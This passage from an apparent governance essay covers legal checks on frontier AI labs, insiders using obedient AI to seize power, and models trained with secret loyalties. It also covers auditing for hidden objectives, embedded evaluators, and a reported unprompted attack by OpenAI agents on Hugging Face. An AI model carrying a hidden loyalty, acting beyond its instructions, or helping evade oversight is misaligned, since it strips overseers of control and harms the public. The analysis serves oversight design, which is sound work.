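For the two labs with this status, the threshold is much easier to meet once their shares are listed. At OpenAI's March 2026 valuation of $852 billion, 2% would be worth about $17 billion, so only the Foundation, Microsoft and perhaps a few other investors could sue. If OpenAI lists its shares, anyone who holds $2 million of them could sue. Anthropic has already listed its shares, so a pension fund or a wealthy critic could easily buy enough to sue. A SpaceX shareholder would need more than 26,000 times as much stock by value to bring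 a derivative suit.

Winning would be much harder, because directors meet their duty if they make an informed, disinterested decision that a person of sound judgment could approve. A board that released a risky model after reading a safety report and discussing the trade-off would almost certainly meet that standard. Delaware created this kind of company in 2013, but its courts have decided hardly any cases about the balancing duty, so nobody knows how bad a decision would have to be to breach it. A court would probably rule against directors who never considered the public purpose or who had a personal stake in the decision.

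Stockholders with standing also have little reason to sue, because a successful suit to make a lab more cautious could lower the value of their shares. Section 367 is therefore mainly useful to investors who bought stock to influence the company, whom directors might understandably regard as a nuisance.

A company can also drop its public benefit status. Delaware used to require two thirds of the votes for this, but since 2020 an ordinary charter amendment has been enough. The change can go unnoticed. Musk's xAI, a Nevada company, began in 2023 as a benefit corporation, Nevada's version of the form, and had given up the status by May 2024. The public learned of this only in August 2025, when CNBC found it in state records.

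A founder with a majority of the votes and a cooperative board could do the same at any lab. Anthropic's trust and the OpenAI Foundation could probably each prevent this, so they protect the public benefit status much more than it protects them.

### Attorneys general

An attorney general can enforce a charity's duties without owning shares. The office can demand documents, ask a court to stop a transaction and, in serious cases, seek the removal of directors. These powers stopped the Hershey trustees' sale and gave California and Delaware enough influence to attach conditions to OpenAI's restructuring. Donors and members of the public rarely have standing to bring such cases, so if the attorney general declines to act, there may be nobody else who can.

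Voters elect the attorneys general of both states, which can make them too eager to intervene, as may have happened at Hershey, or too timid to take on a large employer and its donors. A new attorney general can also lose interest in conditions that a predecessor spent a year negotiating. OpenAI has some protection because it answers to two states, so one could act if the other didn't. But neither office has many people who can judge whether a frontier model is safe, so both would depend heavily on outside experts.

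The power also covers only charities and their assets. No charity controls Meta, SpaceX or Anthropic, so an attorney general who objected to one person's control there would have to rely on other laws, such as those on consumer protection. An attorney general can use those laws to punish a company for deceiving customers, but they contain few rules about who should run it. A lab that wanted a public enforcer could give an attorney general a contractual right to enforce listed parts of its charter, much as OpenAI's memorandum with California does.

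### Stock exchanges and the controlled-company exemption

Nasdaq exempts controlled companies such as SpaceX and Anthropic from most of its rules on independent directors. A company is controlled when one person, group or company has more than half of the votes for directors. It must still have an independent audit committee to oversee its accounts.

The exemption makes sense when a parent company owns most of a subsidiary. The usual defence is that a majority owner has the power and the motive to supervise managers, so independent directors add little. At SpaceX the majority owner is also the chief executive, so the exemption removes the requirement for independent directors where nobody else supervises him. The Council of Institutional Investors asked SpaceX for fully independent committees and either an independent chair or a lead director with real powers.

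A company that publicly declines the controlled-company exemption may give stockholders a promise they can enforce. CBS was a controlled company but promised an independent board, and Bouchard relied on that promise when he found the directors' claim plausible. A lab with a strong founder could make the same promise in its charter, where the founder would find it harder to withdraw.

Exchange rules also help determine whether a judge will examine a founder's deal, because SB 21 presumes that directors are disinterested if the board has found them independent under those rules. Plaintiffs need evidence to rebut the presumption. Nasdaq wrote its definition of independence for routine board appointments, and its specific tests mostly cover jobs, family ties and payments, so a controller's close friend can often pass.

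Nasdaq's strongest penalty for a company that breaks its rules is to remove the company's shares from the exchange. Outside investors would then struggle to sell their stock, but the controller would keep every vote. Exchanges also compete for listings and earn fees from them, so they have little reason to turn away a company as large as SpaceX or Anthropic.

The main benefit of a listing is disclosure. Before SpaceX filed to go public, outsiders could only estimate what it spent on AI. The filing showed that its AI business had an operating loss of about $6.4 billion in 2025, and described Musk's rights in enough detail for investors and journalists to object to them. A listed company must also report its dealings with insiders, and false statements can lead to lawsuits or action by the SEC.

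Buyers can sue over a false statement in the document that registers new shares without proving that anyone lied on purpose, but they must show that their shares came from that offering. Companies usually stop insiders from selling older shares for 180 days, which keeps those shares from mixing with the newly registered ones during that time. SpaceX let some insiders start selling within two to three months, though Musk had to wait 366 days. The Council of Institutional Investors warned that later buyers would have no practical way to prove whether they had bought new shares or older ones.

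Disclosure rules are also based on what matters to investors. They require a company to describe its share classes, but they don't specifically require it to report who can copy its model weights or what its executives ask an unreleased model to do.

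## Command of the models: what ownership rules do not reach

Giving an AI system an instruction doesn't require a stockholder vote. The boards of large American companies typically meet fewer than ten times a year. Between meetings, the chief executive and a small technical group control the models, the computing power and access to both. A charter can specify who appoints every director without limiting that control.

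Supervoting shares, sunset clauses and trusts deal with stockholders, directors and chief executives. But someone with no shares and no board seat could run the computing clusters or lead the team that trains the models, and might be able to misuse the models just as badly.

### The argument about AI-enabled coups

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar give the most detailed version of this worry in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Anyone who seizes power illegally has always needed many people to cooperate. Soldiers have to follow orders and officials have to keep working, and if enough of them refuse, the attempt fails. Davidson and colleagues argue that advanced AI could remove the need for this cooperation.

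A leader could replace the people who might refuse orders with AI systems that obey only the leader. Davidson and colleagues are mainly discussing governments and armies here, but the same could happen inside a lab, where researchers and security staff are most likely to object.

Someone who controls training could also give a model a secret loyalty, so that it appears to serve its users but favours one person when it matters. The loyalty would spread as customers adopted the model, and would be most dangerous in an army or a government. If the lab used the model to help build later models, they might end up with the same loyalty.

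The last part of the argument is that people inside a lab have exclusive access to its strongest systems before anyone else can use them. If those systems were far better than people at planning, persuasion, hacking or weapons design, a few insiders could run many copies while nobody outside had anything comparable to defend themselves with. Exclusive access also makes a secret loyalty easier to create, because the insiders could have AI do work they would otherwise need colleagues to do.

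The argument holds only if AI can do most of the work, reliably obeys, and is beyond what rivals can match, and if there is some way to turn control of a lab into control of a country. It doesn't require that any current executive wants to do this.

### How many people a leader still needs

AI already writes most of the code at the leading labs. The best public evidence on the rest of their research comes from METR, whose staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in 2026, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80%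 of the speed-up.

Speeding up staff in this way does not replace them. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training entirely on its own, although researchers described "signs of life". So in late 2026 a leader who wanted to train a frontier model for a secret purpose would still need skilled people, who could refuse. This may not last long. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

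Suppose a plan needs n people, and each independently has a 5% chance of refusing and telling someone. The chance that nobody does is 0.95ⁿ, so this check weakens as n falls and disappears when the plan needs no one else.

| People the plan needs | Chance that nobody reports it |
| --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.6% |
| 50 | 8% |
| 20 | 36% |
| 10 | 60% |
| 3 | 86% |

Cutting the number from 100 to 50 makes little difference, because someone would still very probably speak up. Cutting it from 20 to 3 lowers the chance that anyone does from about 64% to 14%. The 5% is invented, and real plotters would pick people they trust. If each person had only a 1% chance of reporting, even a plan that needed 100 people would stay secret 37% of the time. But the pattern holds for any fixed chance. Staff refusal can look like a healthy check until AI has taken over most of the work, and then fail quickly. A board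 should therefore track the smallest group that could train or redirect a frontier model, which total headcount doesn't reveal.

A single employee may be enough to expose a chief executive's secret plan. OpenAI's staff used their power in 2023 to bring a chief executive back, which might suggest that employees are a poor check on one, but that revolt needed hundreds of people to act together.

Directors also can't rely on management to tell them when AI has replaced the people who might refuse. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. The company had relied partly on a small staff survey and counted a missing answer as a "no". Anthropic published another risk report six months later, and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated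 R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but said they had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic at least let outsiders check. The board of a lab that didn't might learn of the change much later.

### Doubts about the scenario

The most serious doubt is about physical force. A lab has no army or police, and a government that noticed an attempted coup could arrest the people involved and cut the power to the lab's data centres. Davidson and colleagues would answer that armies will come to rely on AI, and that a lab's leader could act together with a head of state. Both are possible, but armed forces would take years to become that reliant on AI, and many people could object during that time.

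Rivals are another obstacle. Several labs have models of similar strength, so exclusive access to one model gives an insider only a temporary advantage. That advantage could last longer if AI speeds up the lab's research. Suppose a lab is six months ahead of its nearest rival and improves twice as fast. After a year, its lead has grown by 12 months to 18, measured at the rival's pace. But rivals use AI in their research too, and a lead that large would probably attract a government's attention.

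Obedient AI may also be harder to build than the scenario assumes. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without being told to. A plotter would have to rely entirely on such systems and couldn't ask staff to watch them. The plotter would therefore be less likely to end up in charge, but a failed plot could still leave the AI systems with power that no person controls.

Together, these doubts make it very unlikely that the head of a lab could seize a country today. Smaller abuses would not require an army or a long lead over rivals. That person could use unreleased models to monitor employees, gain an advantage over directors, win favours from officials or quietly bias the answers that millions of people get. These abuses could make them much harder to remove, even before a coup was a realistic concern.

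### Limits inside the lab

Armed forces have long required two people to agree before anyone can launch a nuclear weapon, and a lab can apply the same principle to its models. Several people would have to approve any copying of model weights, any removal of safeguards for an internal user, and any change to whom a model obeys. At least one approver should be someone the requester cannot dismiss. At Anthropic, for example, the other founders work under Dario Amodei, so an officer whom only the trust's directors could remove would be a better approver than a second founder.

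The lab should also keep logs of who used its strongest models and for what, in a form that no executive can alter or erase, with a copy outside management's control. Someone has to review these logs, and a lab's systems do far too much for a few part-time directors to follow. The board would therefore need AI to help, preferably a model from another company rather than one the lab's own management had trained. Because the logs would hold trade secrets and private messages, the board should limit who may search them and on what grounds.

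A lab can also try to build refusal into the model. The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 tells the model not to help any person or group, including Anthropic, seize illegitimate power. It compares Claude to the soldiers and officials whose refusal has stopped such attempts. This responds directly to Davidson and colleagues, who recommended rules against this kind of misuse because AI that replaces staff would also take over the staff's role as a check.

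Publishing the rule lets employees and outsiders compare the model's behaviour with it. But the company that writes the rule also trains the model, so the rule protects people only if changing it requires several approvals and it covers the versions that staff use internally. "Illegitimate" is also hard to define in borderline cases, where forceful lobbying or an aggressive takeover bid might look suspicious. And many safety researchers want people to be able to correct a model that has gone wrong, which would be difficult if the model resisted whatever it judged improper. A sensible compromise is for the model to refuse openly to help but not try to stop anyone.

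A model's maker may try to conceal a secret loyalty from auditors. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) tested whether auditors can find a hidden aim by training a model with one and asking four teams to look for it. The three teams that succeeded had the model's weights and training data, while the team that failed could only question the model. The experiment covered one model and one hidden aim, and a skilled insider might hide a loyalty better. It's still good evidence that auditors need access to the training data, which outside testers rarely get.

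Employees may notice problems that audits miss, so they need a way to reach directors or trustees without going through management. Confidentiality agreements should explicitly permit its use. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 shows why the board, rather than the executives concerned, should judge whether a report broke the rules.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

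In September 2026 Amodei promised to give outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's, and Altman pledged the same. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), the main reason for such access is that the tests outsiders used to run shortly before a model's release could not have caught the problems behind the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier.

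Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company equipment and access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR can publish its findings and Anthropic can't veto them. But the company can require redactions within categories set in advance, and it decides what falls into them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some of the information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive.

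The November study of research speed was an early test of these redaction rights. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic also dropped, partway through the study, a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. The dropped check matters more than the redactions for preventing one-person control, because a body watching for misuse has to know how the lab uses its computing power, while the public does not need a company's trade secrets.

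OpenAI announced its own assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table compares the two companies' arrangements.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Publication |
| --- | --- | --- |
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from Anthropic's models and research | No veto, but Anthropic can redact set categories |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Independent, subject to redactions and delays |
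| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly undermine their developers' control | Two reports, with confidential evidence redacted on request |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | One report, with nothing on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

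In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but says the terms fall short of what Altman promised. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, says the same of its own access in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff get six weeks with a handful of models, and OpenAI must approve each person and any request for more access. Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026).

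Two of the publication rules would matter a great deal if an executive were misusing models. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, although it may say that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and those are the ones an insider would be most likely to misuse.

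The safety committee of OpenAI's nonprofit parent receives Transluce's complete, unredacted findings, and Transluce can take concerns to it directly. Every evaluator should have an equivalent right, because redactions do much less harm when a body that can act on the findings sees the full text. Anthropic's trustees should receive METR's unredacted findings on the same terms.

The evaluators also mostly test whether a model works against its developer. A model secretly loyal to the chief executive might pass such a test, since it would be doing what the head of the developer wanted. An evaluator who already has training data and internal transcripts could use them to check whether a model favours any individual over the published rules, and whether anyone has used it without the required approvals.

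Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not. METR has about 35 employees, compared with Anthropic's thousands. It takes no cash from labs but accepts free use of their models, and it shares a research centre with some lab staff. Gyges also traces $10 million of METR's funding to a RAND programme paid for by Coefficient Giving, a funder of nonprofit AI work whose main backers invested in Anthropic. Coefficient's former chief executive now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Gyges concedes that nobody can prove Coefficient meant the money for METR.

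These ties are a good reason to want more than one evaluator, but METR's conduct so far counts against the idea that it is decorative. It has criticised two of Anthropic's risk reports and told the public how much the company redacted. Gyges has a stronger point about authority. Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners who work inside banks, but bank examiners have legal authority, and Anthropic can end METR's access. METR can tell people about a problem but can't order anyone to stop. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) similarly warns that such work may achieve little if the findings have little influence on a company's decisions.

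### Bills that would add legal force

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three main proposals before Congress in early December 2026: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and the SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would also require labs to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and the SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies.

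Requiring approval before release would do little about a leader who never meant to release the model. Government evaluators inside a lab could notice internal misuse, and the company couldn't dismiss them as it could METR. That makes the SAFE AI Act the most useful of the three against one-person control. But most of its measures wouldn't start for 18 months, long enough for about three years of progress at Anthropic's earlier pace.

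All three bills would also give the power to a department whose head the president can dismiss. The US Steel golden share has the same weakness. Davidson and colleagues worry about heads of state at least as much as about lab executives, and a president could tell evaluators to ignore misuse that helped the government. Congress could reduce this danger by having the evaluators report to congressional committees as well, and by letting a lab challenge a blocked release in court.

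### What a board or trust would need to know, and how fast

To stop someone inside the lab from seizing control, a board has to notice the attempt, decide what to do and get its decision carried out before that person finishes. Organisations have so far been slow at this. OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models had attacked Hugging Face, and even the Novo Nordisk Foundation, which acted unusually fast, needed 24 days to replace a board after the dispute became public. Someone could copy a model's weights in an afternoon, whereas these two delays add up to a month.

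Some steps therefore have to wait for approval, because any warning would come too late. For others, a fast, automatic alert would be enough. The deadlines below are rough judgements.

| Event | When the board or trust should hear | What happens in the meantime |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Request to copy weights to a new site | Before the copying | Nobody copies anything |
| Plan to train a model to depart from the published rules | Before training starts | Training waits |
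| Gap in the logs, or an evaluator losing access | Within an hour | Sensitive access stops for those involved |
| Unexplained heavy use of an unreleased model by a few people | Within a day | An outside reviewer gets the records |
| Dismissal of someone who oversees safety or security | Before it takes effect | The person keeps access to the board |
| Fall in the number of people needed to train or redirect a model | Every month | The board reviews who holds access |

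The alerts should go to several people at once, including at least one who understands the technology and doesn't report to the chief executive. A full board may take days to assemble, so any two independent directors or trustees should be able to freeze access for, say, 72 hours. The freeze would lapse unless the board confirmed it. Requiring two people would keep the freeze itself from giving one person control, and the short limit would reduce the disruption from a false alarm. OpenAI, for example, paused some of its training for days at a time in 2026 and still launched Astra.

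Someone also has to carry out the freeze, and the staff who hold the credentials work for the person it would restrain. They should know in advance whose order to follow and what proof to ask for. A lab that rents its computing power could also instruct its suppliers to suspend certain computing jobs when the trustees tell them to. Amazon and Google could do this for Anthropic, but this would give two large investors the power to halt its work, so the contract would have to restrict that power carefully. xAI runs its own data centres, so a freeze there would depend on Musk's employees.
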